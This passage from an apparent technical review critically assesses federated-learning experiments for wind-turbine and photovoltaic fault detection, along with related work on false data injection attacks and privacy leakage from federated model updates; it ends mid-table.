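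This is concept shift combined with unequal data volumes, much like the invented pair of farms at 30 and 50 °C in the previous section. The error is dangerous for monitoring because a bearing at Penmanshiel could have heated up by about 16 degrees before reaching the temperature the model predicted for a healthy bearing.

Fine-tuning reversed most of the increase in error, but the remaining error of 0.82 °C was still twice that of the model trained within the farm. The researchers ask whether a model that has to change this much retains anything from the other farms. Its error was still lower than the 1.00 °C from local training, which suggests that it does. Part of the gain may come from the extra training, since fine-tuning trains the model on the same local data again. A local model retrained in the same way would have been a useful control.

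Grataloup and colleagues also tried FedProx, which did slightly worse than federated averaging both within and across farms. They explain that FedProx mainly addresses differences in the inputs, and wind speeds at the three farms were similar. The farms differed in the bearing temperature that went with a given wind speed, and as the theory predicts, holding clients close to a joint model doesn't help with that difference.

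### The Kelmarsh exception

Training within the farm had the lowest error in ten of the twelve combinations of farm and season. The two exceptions were both at Kelmarsh. In the run that started in September, the difference was negligible (0.80 against 0.83 °C). In the June run, training across farms had an error of 0.96 °C, against 1.89 °C within the farm and 2.08 °C for local training. Without the June run, the two federated methods had nearly equal errors at Kelmarsh, about 0.53 °C within the farm and 0.55 °C across farms.

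The June models were trained on summer data and tested on a period that ran well into September. For a week in mid-September, the local model's predictions were far off. Wind speeds were slightly higher in the test period than in training, and outside temperatures were slightly lower, so the researchers suspect that the local model's training data did not cover the conditions that week. The other farms' data may have included similar conditions.

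If that is right, the exception matters more than its size suggests, because a new farm has data from only part of a year. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known and rests on one bad week at one farm. Grataloup and colleagues also point out that an operator could reduce the problem without any partners by retraining the model as new data arrives.

### From 84 days to 18

The experiment's most practical claim is that federated training shortens the wait for a usable model. Local training needed the full 84 days of data to reach its best accuracy, and Grataloup and colleagues checked when federated training first matched it. Within a farm, the fine-tuned model needed only 18 days of data, 66 fewer than local training. Training across farms took about 26 days, 58 fewer, though the reduction for individual farms ranged from four weeks to more than ten.

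The result is less surprising when the data is totalled across turbines. Four turbines with 18 days each have 72 turbine-days, not far from the 84 of a single turbine, so within a farm, a neighbour's data was about as useful as the turbine's own. Across farms, twelve turbines with 26 days each have 312 turbine-days, so the same accuracy took nearly four times as much data as with a single turbine.

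The 84 days are also a modest target, since Gück and colleagues required a full year of data for every training set. A joint model trained on 18 days of data matched a local model trained on 84 days over a single month. Nobody has shown that it would match a model trained on a full year, or that it would stay accurate through the next winter.

The experiment also did not test a new turbine joining a fleet with years of records, which is what would happen in practice and would interest most operators. All twelve turbines were equally new, with the same number of weeks of data. In an older fleet, the saving might be larger, because the existing records cover every season. Or the new turbine might fare as Penmanshiel did, because its two weeks of data would count for very little against ten years.

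### Icing: three days of ice and twenty turbines

Blade icing is a popular test because experts can label it. *Prototype-based Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Blade Icing Detection in Wind Turbines* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from ten turbines at each of two Chinese farms about 700 km apart. The records cover 15 days at one farm and 16 at the other, all in February 2019. Ice formed on one day at the first farm and on two days at the second.

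The method, FedHPb, combines averaged features from the turbines instead of averaging their models. Each turbine's network turns a stretch of data into a list of features. The turbine averages these lists separately for its icing and normal examples and sends the two averages, called prototypes, to the server. The server combines the prototypes from all turbines and returns the result. Each turbine then adjusts its network so that its prototypes move towards the shared ones of the same class and away from those of the other class.

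With 20 normal examples for every icing example in training, FedHPb reached a balanced accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 70.0% for federated averaging. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of icing examples and the share of normal examples that a model classifies correctly. With 100 normal examples per icing example, FedHPb reached 85.4% and federated averaging reached 63.7%.

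However, little of this lead seems to come from cooperation. Qi and colleagues also ran their method without the term that ties each turbine's prototypes to the shared ones, which amounts to local training because each network then learns only from its own turbine. Balanced accuracy at 20 to 1 was 96.44% without the exchange and 96.53% with it. At 100 to 1, they used a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real events that the model detects), with more weight on recall. It was 73.04% without the exchange and 73.08% with it. The large lead over federated averaging therefore probably comes from letting each turbine keep its own network and from giving rare icing examples extra weight.

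The test was also easier than real operation. At the farm with a single icing day, the icing examples for training and testing must come from the same day, so a model can score well by recognising that cold spell. The test set also had only ten normal examples for every icing example. If a model catches 96.5% of icing and wrongly flags 3.5% of normal data, which fits the reported scores, about 73% of its alarms would be correct at that ratio, but only 22% would be correct at 100 to 1.

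### Gearboxes, blades and a half-second recording

Fed-FF, which Wang and colleagues tested on data from Yunnan, Jiangsu and Shanghai, combines features from different farms and speeds up training. It reached an average accuracy of 93.83%, beat several other diagnosis methods and cut communication by up to 94.71%. Using three real datasets from different regions makes this a clearly broader test than one on a single farm. But accuracy is a weak measure of fault detection. If one record in ten is faulty, a classifier that raises no false alarms can score 93.83% while missing about six in ten of the faulty records.

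Farms also differ in which faults they have had. *A Federated Learning Framework for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbines* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for this problem. Each turbine learns from its own faults and uploads the result only once, in a form other than ordinary model parameters. The server then trains a diagnosis model that covers the faults of all turbines, and can also use unlabelled data. In the scenarios where the turbines' faults differed most, accuracy improved by more than 22.1% over the methods compared. Plain averaging should do worst in those scenarios, so the margin would probably be smaller in a fleet with a more even mix of faults.

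*Adaptive federated fault diagnosis framework for wind turbine reliability* (Irfan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest dataset and has the least convincing result. It presents AF2D, which weights clients in the average according to how similar their data and updates are. AF2D also shrinks the model to run on modest hardware, which cut memory use by about 54%. It classified 91.3% of examples correctly, against 87.8% for federated averaging.

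The data consists of 35 vibration recordings. *Wind Turbine Blades Fault Diagnosis based on Vibration Dataset Analysis* (Ogaili, Jaber and Hamzah, 2023), which published them, reports 500 samples per channel at 1,000 samples per second, so each recording lasts half a second and all 35 last 17.5 seconds. One recording is 2.9% of the set, so a lead of 3.5 percentage points amounts to little more than one recording. Cutting the recordings into many short pieces gives finer percentages, but pieces of the same half-second are hardly independent tests.

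The number of turbines is also uncertain. Irfan and colleagues refer to six, whereas Ogaili and colleagues list three healthy and three faulty sets of measurements (the faults are cracks, surface wear and imbalance), so the six "turbines" may be six conditions. When Irfan and colleagues tested the method with 18 clients, communication nearly tripled, and 35 recordings would leave each client with about two. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting and say that the method has trouble with severe faults, which operators most need to detect.

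### Did federated training beat pooled training?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Regularized Federated Learning for Superior Generalization in Wind Turbine Diagnostics*, report that pooled training did worse than federated training, even though it has access to everything that federated training has. They split one public dataset among ten simulated clients and trained a classifier for six operating states, including normal operation and bearing failure. The table shows averages over ten runs.

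| | Pooled training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| Precision | 63% | 75% |
| Recall | 68% | 72% |

The two columns differ in the model used as well as in where the data was. The federated model was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The pooled model was LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Li, Zhou and colleagues chose LightGBM as a strong baseline because tree methods often beat neural networks on tabular data. They used a neural network on the federated side because its parameters, unlike decision trees, are easy to average. But they never trained the neural network on the pooled data, so the federated model's ten-point lead could come from federated training or from a network that suits this dataset better.

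The amount of training also differed. Both models trained for 50 rounds, but in each round LightGBM took one more step of tree-building, while every client in the federated network made a full pass through its own data. LightGBM's accuracy levelled off early, so more rounds might not have helped, but other settings might have.

Li, Zhou and colleagues believe that federated training performed better because averaging stops the model from fitting the quirks of any one client. They strengthen this effect with FedProx's penalty. The idea is plausible, since constraining a model can improve its results on new data. To test it, one could train the same network three times: on pooled data, with plain federated averaging, and with the penalty added. If the federated versions still performed better, that would support the explanation.

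Neither of the Bern studies trained on pooled data, so they can't show how federated training compares with pooled training. *A Behaviour-Aware Federated Forecasting Framework for Distributed Stand-Alone Wind Turbines* still provides the most direct comparison in wind. Pooled training clearly outperformed federated training on its data from Danish turbines. That result concerned power forecasts and may not hold for fault detection, but it is a reason to doubt that federated training is generally better.

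### What a replay leaves out

Experiments that replay recorded data involve no unreliable connections or disagreements between companies. Qi and colleagues ran all twenty clients on one server. In the Bern experiments, a single team cleaned all the data the same way and gave every client the same inputs, whereas real farms name and record their data differently.

Having all the data in one place also makes problems easier to diagnose. Grataloup and colleagues could explain Penmanshiel's failure because they could plot its bearing temperatures next to those of the other farms and count its missing values. In a real federation, the coordinator would see that a client reported a large error, but someone would have to find the cause without looking at the data.

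The experiment also covers few independent sites. Its twelve turbines stand on three farms, and the four on each farm share the same weather, the same type of machine and often the same maintenance crew. The test of whether farms should cooperate therefore has only three participants, and one of them produced nearly all of the severe failure. The researchers call for tests with more farms, other inputs and other degrees of imbalance.

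They also tuned the network on the full dataset of one Penmanshiel turbine, and concede that this may not reflect practice, where data builds up gradually. Tuning on the full dataset makes the savings look more certain than they are. An operator with 18 days of data would have to choose the network's size and learning rate from those 18 days, or use settings from another farm that may not suit its own turbines.

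### Prediction error is not a count of faults

The Bern experiments measure success by how closely a model predicts temperature or power. A smaller error allows a lower alarm threshold. The rule from the earlier bearing example sets the threshold at three times the root mean square error. Under this rule, fine-tuning would lower the threshold for the data-poor turbines of 2023 from 12.9 to 12.3 °C, which would make little difference. For the twelve turbines of 2025, the threshold would fall from about 5.4 to 3.3 °C if errors followed a bell curve. A bearing that runs 4 °C too hot would then trigger an alarm with the joint model but not with the local one. Operating records would be needed to determine how many failures this would prevent.

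A low error can also mean that the model has missed a fault. If a bearing is already wearing out during the weeks used for fine-tuning, the model learns its high temperature as normal. If the bearing is still hot in the test period, the error is small and the operator gets no warning. A model that still predicted the temperature of a healthy bearing, based on data from the whole fleet, would have a larger error but be more useful. Fine-tuning is the step most likely to cause this problem, and both Bern studies relied on it for their good results.

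The three-farm experiment compares only prediction errors, though the researchers could also have checked the models against recorded failures. *Description of the SCADA dataset of the EDP onshore wind farm* (2026) covers a log of 28 confirmed component failures. *EDP OpenData Details* (2024), a catalogue from the International Energy Agency's wind research programme (IEA Wind), lists 16 of them in 2016 and 12 in 2017. The experiment's training and test periods span almost all of 2017, so for any gearbox failures among those 12, the researchers could have tested whether the joint model would have raised an alarm earlier than the local one.

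Catching these failures is much harder than the scores above 90% in other studies suggest. In *Fault Identification in Wind Turbines*, Pinna, Toso and colleagues pooled data from five EDP turbines and trained simple classifiers to recognise records from the 60 days before each failure. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best F1 score was 46% for transformers, 32% for gearboxes and 17% for the hydraulic system. The best gearbox model recognised only 22% of the pre-failure records, and 62% of its flags were correct.

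These were basic methods from 2022, and newer ones may do better. The scoring was also strict, because it counted every ten-minute record, whereas an operator needs only one lasting alarm per failure. Even so, the results differ greatly from those on half-second recordings of cracked blades. On a real farm, nobody knows exactly when a fault began, and the data from many of the 60 days before a failure may look healthy because the machine was still healthy then.

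### A test on failures at unseen farms

An operator considering joining a federation wants to know whether the shared model would detect failures at a farm whose data wasn't used to train it. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* (2024), which doesn't use federated learning, shows how limited the evidence for this can be. Its data covers eight fault cases from seven turbines at five wind parks, with six cases for training and two for testing. One of the test cases came from a park already in the training data, so only one test case, a bearing fault, came from an unseen park, and the detection rate there could only be 0% or 100%.

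A better test could run as follows:

1. Leave out whole farms. Their data must not influence the structure of the network, the scaling of the inputs or the joint training.
2. Give each of these farms the finished joint model and a few weeks of its own data for fine-tuning, and set the alarm threshold from those weeks alone.
3. Run the model forward through several years of records in their original order, including repairs, software updates and missing data.
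4. Compare the alarms with repair records. Count the failures caught, the days of warning and the false alarms per turbine and year, separately for each farm.
5. Repeat everything with local and with pooled training of the same network.

The *CARE to Compare* dataset comes with a score by Gück and colleagues that rewards a model for detecting anomalies, recognising normal behaviour, raising few false alarms and giving early warning. Its current release has 45 stretches of data that lead up to a fault and 50 that show normal operation. *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses the dataset with controls against leakage of test-period information into training. It reports missed events as well as false alarms, since a model can avoid false alarms by raising no alarms at all. A federated study could adopt the same rules and hold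 out whole farms for testing.

Finding enough failures is harder. If a model catches 36 of 45, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 65% to 90%. Suppose a locally trained model catches 70% of failures and a jointly trained one catches 80%. A study would need about 290 failures for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both models are run on the same turbines and mostly detect the same failures, around 110 failures could be enough.

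No single farm has that many, but a group of operators might. They wouldn't have to publish their repair records, because each operator could run both models on its own turbines and report only how many failures each model caught, how early it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised.

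## Experiments on photovoltaic arrays

Federated research on solar faults has had less data than the wind experiments, which could draw on long SCADA records from several farms. The most detailed solar experiment uses faults that researchers staged on a single array. It diagnoses them from current-voltage curves, which most plants don't record in normal operation.

### What a current-voltage curve shows

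A current-voltage curve shows the current a panel or string delivers at each voltage. The current is highest at zero voltage, where it depends mainly on the sunlight. As the voltage rises, the curve stays almost flat, then bends at a "knee", where power is highest, and drops to zero at the open-circuit voltage.

Take a string of 22 panels, each with an open-circuit voltage of 21.5 V and a short-circuit current of 6.03 A. In full sun, the curve of the healthy string starts at 6.03 A and ends at 473 V. Three common faults change it in different ways:

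| Fault | Effect on the curve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | It ends at a lower voltage | With two panels shorted, it ends at 430 V |
| Degradation (higher series resistance) | The ends stay put, but the knee sags | An extra 8 ohms cost 46 V at 5.71 A |
| Partial shading | It has a step | With six panels half shaded, the current is about 6 A up to roughly 280 V, then about 3 A |

The step comes from bypass diodes, which let current flow around a shaded panel. According to *Module-level sensor system detects faults in large photovoltaic power plants early* (2026), a news item from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT), working diodes also limit the loss from a broken panel, but if the diodes are defective, the string's output drops significantly.

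Weather also changes the current-voltage curve. One shorted panel out of 22 lowers the open-circuit voltage by 4.5%. If the voltage falls by 0.36% per degree, a typical figure for silicon panels, 13 °C of warming lowers it by about as much. A classifier therefore needs the temperature and the sunlight as well as the curve.

The protection system misses some of these faults. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fuse may not melt during a short circuit between two lines if the sunlight is weak. It puts the fuse rating at up to 1.56 times the short-circuit current, or 9.4 A for the panels above. In an array of ten such strings, the nine healthy ones can feed up to 54 A into a faulty one in full sun, but only about 8 A at 15% of full sun, which is below the fuse's rating. A monitoring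 model that recognised the fault in weak light would add to safety, because the fuse gives no protection then.

Recording a current-voltage curve requires sweeping the array through its whole voltage range. A working plant keeps its panels near the knee of the curve, so its ordinary logs contain only one point at a time. According to BINDT, large plants usually monitor only strings or inverters, which hides the condition of individual panels.

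### From the curve to a fault classifier

In *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Fault Diagnosis of PV Stations*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) converted each current-voltage curve into a table of 40 rows and four columns for the classifier. The raw curve had about 400 unevenly spaced points. The researchers took 20 points at equal steps of voltage, which cover the flat part well, and 20 at equal steps of current, which cover the steep part. They sorted the points by voltage and gave each one a row with its voltage and current, plus the temperature and sunlight.

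The classifier was a convolutional network, which detects local patterns such as a step or a sagging knee. Its layer sizes imply about 900 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter a model update is smaller than 4 kilobytes.

### Training without a coordinator

The method of Liu and colleagues has no coordinator. Each plant, which they call an agent, trains its own model and combines it with those of the others. This avoids two problems of ordinary federated averaging: a crash of the central server stops training, and fast clients have to wait for slow ones. A round goes like this for one agent:

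1. It trains its model on its own data.
2. It checks which other agents have sent it a model. Once it has enough, it exchanges parameters with those agents and tells the rest to skip the round. The threshold, L, counts the agent itself, so with L = 2 it needs only one other model.
3. It averages the models, weighted by amount of data. For agents that have not sent a new model, it uses their previous one.
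4. It compares the accuracy of the joint model with that of its own model and keeps the better one for the next round. The first time, it always takes the joint model.

Step 3 in symbols is

G = Σ (dᵢ / D) wᵢ(new) + Σ (dⱼ / D) wⱼ(old)

where the first sum runs over the L agents with new models and the second over the others. d is an agent's amount of data and D is the total. Suppose three agents have equal amounts of data and a model with one parameter. The first has just reached 6 and receives 9 from the second. The third is still training, and its last value was 3. The first agent computes (6 + 9 + 3) / 3 = 6 and carries on. If the third agent later arrives at 6, waiting for it would have given 7. The agent has saved time at the cost of using an outdated number.

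Outdated models keep their full weight in this formula. If a plant leaves permanently, its last model continues to influence the average until the other plants remove it.

Step 4 protects a plant from a joint model that suits it badly, like the one that was 16 °C off at Penmanshiel. But because data stays local, an agent can test models only on faults it has had. An agent without shading examples can't tell that a joint model has learned to recognise shading, so it may keep a local model that can't recognise it. In one simulated experiment, an agent's longest run of identical uploads averaged 17. When every agent had examples of every fault, the longest runs averaged two or fewer. Liu and colleagues consider even the longer runs acceptable, and the joint models eventually became accurate. Their convergence proof is less reassuring because it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't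 have.

### Wires, umbrellas and a resistor

The researchers staged the faults on a real array with two parallel strings of 22 panels. They connected panels with wires to create short circuits, covered some with umbrellas for partial shading, and put an 8-ohm resistor in series with the array to imitate degradation. They recorded 100 curves for each fault and 100 for normal operation, in different weather but within a narrow range of temperature and sunlight.

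Three agents took part in six experiments. Each agent had 100 normal samples and 100 samples of each fault assigned to it, and used 70% of them for training and 30% for testing. In experiment 1, each agent had a different fault. In experiment 4, agent 1 had all three faults, agent 2 had only degradation and agent 3 had only shading. In experiment 6, every agent had all three faults.

Every agent that trained alone reached about 99% accuracy on its own test samples. But in experiment 4, agents 2 and 3 scored 62.5% on the combined test samples of all three agents. Federated training raised their accuracy to about 99%, almost the same as training on pooled data.

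### Where the 62.5% comes from

The 62.5% follows from the way the researchers divided the samples. In experiment 4, the agents had 800 samples in total: 300 normal, 100 with short circuits, 200 with degradation and 200 with shading. Agent 2 had trained on normal operation and degradation, which make up 500 of the 800, or 62.5%. It got nearly all of those right and could not get any of the others right, because its model had never seen an example with those labels. The same calculation works for agent 3 and for agent 2's other experiments:

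| Experiment | All samples | Samples of states agent 2 had trained on | Share of unseen states | Reported gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 33.3% | about 33 points |
| 2 | 700 | 500 | 28.6% | about 28 points |
| 3 | 700 | 400 | 42.9% | about 43 points |
| 4 | 800 | 500 | 37.5% | about 38 points |
| 5 | 900 | 700 | 22.2% | about 23 points |

Joining the federation helped agent 2 recognise the fault types it lacked, but added almost nothing else because the agent already recognised its own faults nearly perfectly. That ability is still useful to a plant that has never had a short circuit, and the result matches what Lu and colleagues found with laboratory bearings.

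But the size of the gain depends on how the researchers divided the samples, so it is a poor guide to the gain at a real plant. That gain would depend on how often unfamiliar faults occur there and on whether other plants' examples of them look similar enough.

### How much the savings matter

Liu and colleagues compared their method with federated learning that uses a coordinator and waits for its clients. Their method sent about 60%, 67% and 51% fewer parameters before training converged in the first three experiments, and more than 16% fewer in experiment 6. In experiment 2, it also reduced training time by about 65%.

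Each update is smaller than 4 kilobytes, so cutting traffic by two-thirds makes no practical difference to a solar plant. The shorter training time could matter more for larger models, or if some plants had much slower computers. However, all three agents ran on one laptop, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs over real connections or when a plant goes offline for a week.

### 11,904 simulated curves

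To cover more weather conditions, the researchers simulated an array with three parallel strings of six panels. They used 31 temperatures from 10 to 70 °C and 96 levels of sunlight from 50 to 1,000 watts per square metre. This gave 31 × 96 = 2,976 curves for each of the four states, or 11,904 in total. Federated training again reached about 99%.

The simulation includes the weak light in which fuses can fail. Even if all the errors had occurred at the 11 dimmest light levels, up to 150 watts per square metre, the model would have been about 91% accurate at those levels.

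In other ways, the simulated test was easier than the real one. Each agent that had a given state received all 2,976 curves for it, so agents with the same state held identical copies. If they split their copies into training and test sets independently, about 91% of one agent's normal test curves would also have been in another agent's training set. Neighbouring curves were also nearly the same, because their conditions differed by only 2 °C or 10 watts per square metre.

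Each type of simulated fault had only one severity. Shading always halved the sunlight, and degradation always added 3 ohms of resistance. By the panel ratings in the paper, that added resistance would cut the simulated array's output in full sun by more than 40%, and the 8-ohm resistor would cut the real array's by nearly a quarter. Operators would want to detect degradation long before output fell that far, but neither test shows how small a fault the model can recognise.

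### Three agents but only one array

All the real curves came from the same 44 panels. The three "plants" also had the same wiring, measuring device and climate, and differed only in which faults they had. In the theory section's terms, this tests different fault mixes without any concept shift. The simulation has no concept shift either, because all agents used the same simulated array and weather.

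Data from real plants could easily conflict. Suppose plant A has strings of 22 panels and plant B has strings of 18 panels of the same type. B's healthy strings have an open-circuit voltage of 387 V, as does a string at plant A with four shorted panels. The same curve then indicates a healthy string at B and a short circuit at A, so a joint model that receives only voltage, current and weather data can't classify it correctly at both. Dividing each curve by the string's rated voltage and current would solve this problem, but it would not remove differences in how panel types respond to heat or weak light, or in how their faults develop.

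Differences in climate should be easier to handle, because temperature and sunlight are among the inputs. Plants in cold and hot climates could even fill gaps in each other's data. The researchers could have tested this with their simulation by giving one agent only the cold curves and another only the hot ones.

The closest evidence on hardware differences comes from a task other than fault detection. *FedAvgIm* (2026) trains a joint model of inverters' impedance, which describes how their current responds to changes in voltage. When the inverters had the same circuit structure and differed only in their parameters, the joint model had low errors for nearly all of them and clearly beat local training. When the differences were stronger, one inverter had a much higher error than the rest. For solar plants, this suggests starting with partners that use the same type of inverter.

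### Faults inside the inverter

An inverter switches transistors on and off. If one stops conducting, called an open-circuit fault, part of the current's waveform goes missing. In a typical three-phase inverter with six switches, the missing part shows which switch has failed. Unlike the shape of a dirty panel's curve, this pattern depends little on the site, so it might transfer well between plants with the same inverter design.

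*Collaboratively Diagnosing IGBT Open-circuit Faults in Photovoltaic Inverters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied federated learning to open-circuit faults in IGBTs, a kind of transistor used in many inverters. Each plant had different faults and averaged its model with those of its neighbours, again without a coordinator. The researchers report accurate diagnosis of all fault types. They also simulated lost messages and found that training still worked, because plants exchanged models over many rounds and one lost message did little harm. This test is a useful addition to the work on arrays, which assumes that every message arrives. The study doesn't settle whether plants with different inverters could share a model.

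### Real data from 300 roofs, but no faults

No federated study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a fault model on data from several real solar plants, or on the thermal images that operators use to find hot spots in panels.

Lack of data is only part of the reason. *A Study on the Impact of Categorical Alarm Data in Power Estimation* (Ruiz Amantegui, Vu and Do) used data from over a hundred inverters at several plants to detect anomalies. *Analysis of fault detection and defect categorization in photovoltaic inverters* (Malik, Daßler and colleagues, 2025) studied inverter faults in large grid-connected systems and sorted the fault patterns into four clusters. *SolarFCD* (Ijaz, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a large image dataset and benchmark for classifying solar faults. A federated study could divide such data by plant or owner and compare federated with pooled training.

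The study closest to a federated test on a real solar fleet is *Privacy-Preserving Generation Fraud Detection for Distributed Photovoltaic Systems* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which concerns fraud rather than faults. It used half-hourly records from 300 Australian homes with solar panels, divided into five communities. The records presumably contained no real fraud, so the researchers simulated it by inflating the reported output or shifting it to hours with higher prices. These fraudulent samples made up 15% of the total.

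| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Federated averaging | 95.6% | 84.2% |
| Their method, with private last layers and shared class averages | 96.9% | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures look close together because a model that never reported fraud would already score 85%. F1 shows a clearer gain from cooperation. The method also worked reasonably well for a community left out of joint training. It still reached an F1 of 85.6% after the researchers adapted the model with 5% of that community's labelled training data.

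Federated training could not make up for a season missing from every home's training data. The researchers trained the model with federated averaging on three seasons of one year and tested it on the fourth season of the next. F1 was about 81% for spring and autumn, but only 67.5% for winter and 54.2% for summer. All 300 homes were in one electricity network's area, so their records all lacked the same season. A new solar plant would need partners with longer records or in a different climate.

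Daily sunlight data also improved fraud detection. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with the community's seasonal average, F1 fell from 84.2% to 74.7%. Daily data probably helps fault detection too, because without it, a model can't distinguish a weak panel from a cloudy afternoon. The fraud results can't replace a test on faults, though, because this kind of fraud makes output look too high or moves it to another time of day, while most faults reduce output.

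### When a fault and an attack look alike

Low output can also result from an attack. *Catching Anomalous Distributed Photovoltaics* (2017) describes attackers who change an inverter's settings so that it delivers, for example, only half the available power. This does less damage than disconnecting the system but is hard to detect, because solar output fluctuates anyway. Disconnection can also be hard to identify as an attack, because owners sometimes switch their systems off and on.

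In a false data injection attack, someone falsifies the measurements or control signals. A classifier trained only on normal operation and three faults must assign every curve to one of those four states, so it cannot identify false data. If an attacker halves the reported current, the classifier will report a fault or normal operation, and a technician may look for shading that doesn't exist.

In *Decentralized Anomaly Characterization Certificates in Cyber-Physical Power Electronics Based Power Systems*, Gupta, Sahoo and colleagues (2021) show why protection systems need to distinguish faults from attacks. They simulated a small network with five generators connected through inverters. A short circuit, a falsified frequency target and a falsified voltage correction each raised the output current to 1.5 times its nominal value, the threshold at which a relay would trip. Tripping correctly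 isolates the damaged section after a short circuit, but during either attack it disconnects healthy equipment and leaves the false signal in place.

The simulated disturbances differed in the first few milliseconds. Short circuits lowered the voltage, while falsified voltage signals first moved it into a different range because a slower control loop responded to them. Gupta and colleagues could tell the disturbances apart within 5 milliseconds using only local measurements of voltage and frequency. They left stealthy attacks to future work. A model that works on ten-minute averages can't use such brief differences.

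Ahsan and colleagues get more information by comparing three copies of the same measurement: the value measured in the field, the value in the network message and the value in the control software's log. If all three agree but the value is abnormal, a fault is likely. If the field value differs from the other two, someone may have changed the message on the way. The table shows three of their five cases, with the readings rounded.

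| What really happened | Field reading | Reading in message and log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | Fault |
| Falsified message | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | Falsified data |
| Fault, plus a slightly altered message | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | Falsified data |

In the last case, the attacker hid a real fault by changing the message by about 4%. The analyst noticed the tampering but mistook it for the cause of the failure. The researchers constructed these event sequences themselves, so the cases show how the method can succeed or fail but not how often. The comparison also needs network traffic and software logs, which none of the federated fault models use.

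Separate sensors are another option. pvbuzz, a solar news site, reports that researchers at the University of Georgia used one voltage sensor and one current sensor on a converter to distinguish normal operation, open circuits, short circuits and cyberattacks. In utility-scale plants, the many existing measurements can be checked against one another. pv magazine's *New methodology to prevent false data injection attacks in PV plants* covers a University of Seville method that uses state estimation, which infers the plant's most plausible state from its measurements and can reveal readings that don't fit that state.

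Federated learning can also train the attack detector itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues presented such a detector for solar farms in *A Federated Learning Framework for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (March 2022). It learns to recognise falsified measurements at inverters and at the converters that adjust the panels' direct current, and they report that it detects attacks efficiently without sharing raw data. Plants have even fewer examples of attacks than of faults, so they have a strong reason to learn from one another. But a detector can learn only from attacks that someone has labelled correctly. If a plant labels a falsified reading as "shading", its next model update will carry that mistake to the other plants, even if nobody intended to poison the training.

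## Experiments on data leakage and tampering in joint training

In federated learning, the coordinator's server doesn't store clients' temperature and alarm records, but an attacker who breaks in may find model updates that depend on each client's data. Keeping the data local also prevents others from inspecting it, so a single client that trains on false data or sends a false update can spoil the model for everyone.

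### What "the data never leaves" protects

Energy papers often treat local storage and privacy as nearly the same. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning for Distributed Photovoltaic Disaggregation under Statistical Heterogeneity*, write that sending only model updates can significantly enhance privacy. Their method estimates the solar output hidden in households' net electricity use. Regional data centres collect the meter readings and share only the lower layers of their neural networks with a cloud server. The readings therefore leave the house, and "local" means that they stay at the regional data centre. Sharing fewer layers gives an attacker less information, but those layers still depend on the readings.

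Besides the coordinator, the other clients can learn something from joint training because they receive the joint model, and so can anyone who later buys or steals the model and tests it. A defence against one of these parties may do nothing against the others.

### Rebuilding data from an update

An attacker who knows the model and the training settings can search for data that would have produced the observed update. *Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that sending new parameters instead of the training step gives little protection, because an attacker who knows the learning rate (the size of the steps) can estimate the step from the parameters. The coordinator usually sets the learning rate and therefore knows it.

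Most of the early demonstrations recovered images from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about turbines. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on time series, including three electricity-use datasets. In the main electricity dataset, each example covered two days at 15-minute intervals, and the model used the first day to predict the second. The attacker was a coordinator who follows the rules but tries to learn the participants' data, and who has some similar data for comparison.

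The error measure runs from 0 (perfect recovery) to 2. If every recovered value were 10% too high, it would be about 0.1.

| Network | Examples per update | Error, first day | Error, second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Simple convolutional | 1 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Temporal convolutional | 1 | 0.08 | below 0.00001 |
| Temporal convolutional | 2 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
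| Temporal convolutional | 4 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Temporal convolutional, attacker uses typical patterns | 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

With one example per update, the attacker recovered the household's electricity use almost exactly from the simpler networks. One reason is that these networks have far more parameters than the example has values. Judging by its layer sizes, the fully connected network has more than 12,000 parameters, while the example has 192 values. All the networks had hidden layers of 64 units, so the experiment doesn't show how leakage changes with model size.

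The number of parameters alone doesn't predict leakage, though. Four examples contain only 768 values, still far fewer than the number of parameters, yet recovery was much worse until the attacker used knowledge of daily cycles and trends. That knowledge may help less with turbines, because wind power has a weaker daily cycle than household electricity use, but it may help considerably with solar output, which has a very strong one.

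Recurrent networks leaked less. The attacker recovered only the general trend when the whole network was recurrent, but a fully connected output layer left the second day exposed. Meijer and colleagues did not attack an LSTM, the type of recurrent network used in the Bern experiment across three farms.

This test differs from a real fleet most in the amount of training behind each update. Meijer and colleagues assumed a single training step on a small batch, whereas each update in the first Bern experiment combined the effects of three passes through thousands of readings. Recovering individual readings from such an update should be much harder, but the table doesn't show by how much.

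### Testing whether a record was used

A membership test tries to determine whether certain data was in the training set. It works because models usually predict data they trained on a little better than new data. The test can't reveal unknown readings because the attacker must already have the data being tested.

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on household electricity use and EEG recordings of brain activity. Each model trained on data from 20 households or people and used 100 time steps to forecast the next 20. The attacker could only submit inputs and see the forecasts. The table shows the best result among the attacks tried.

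| Data and model | Single records identified, with 0.1% false positives | People or households identified, with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
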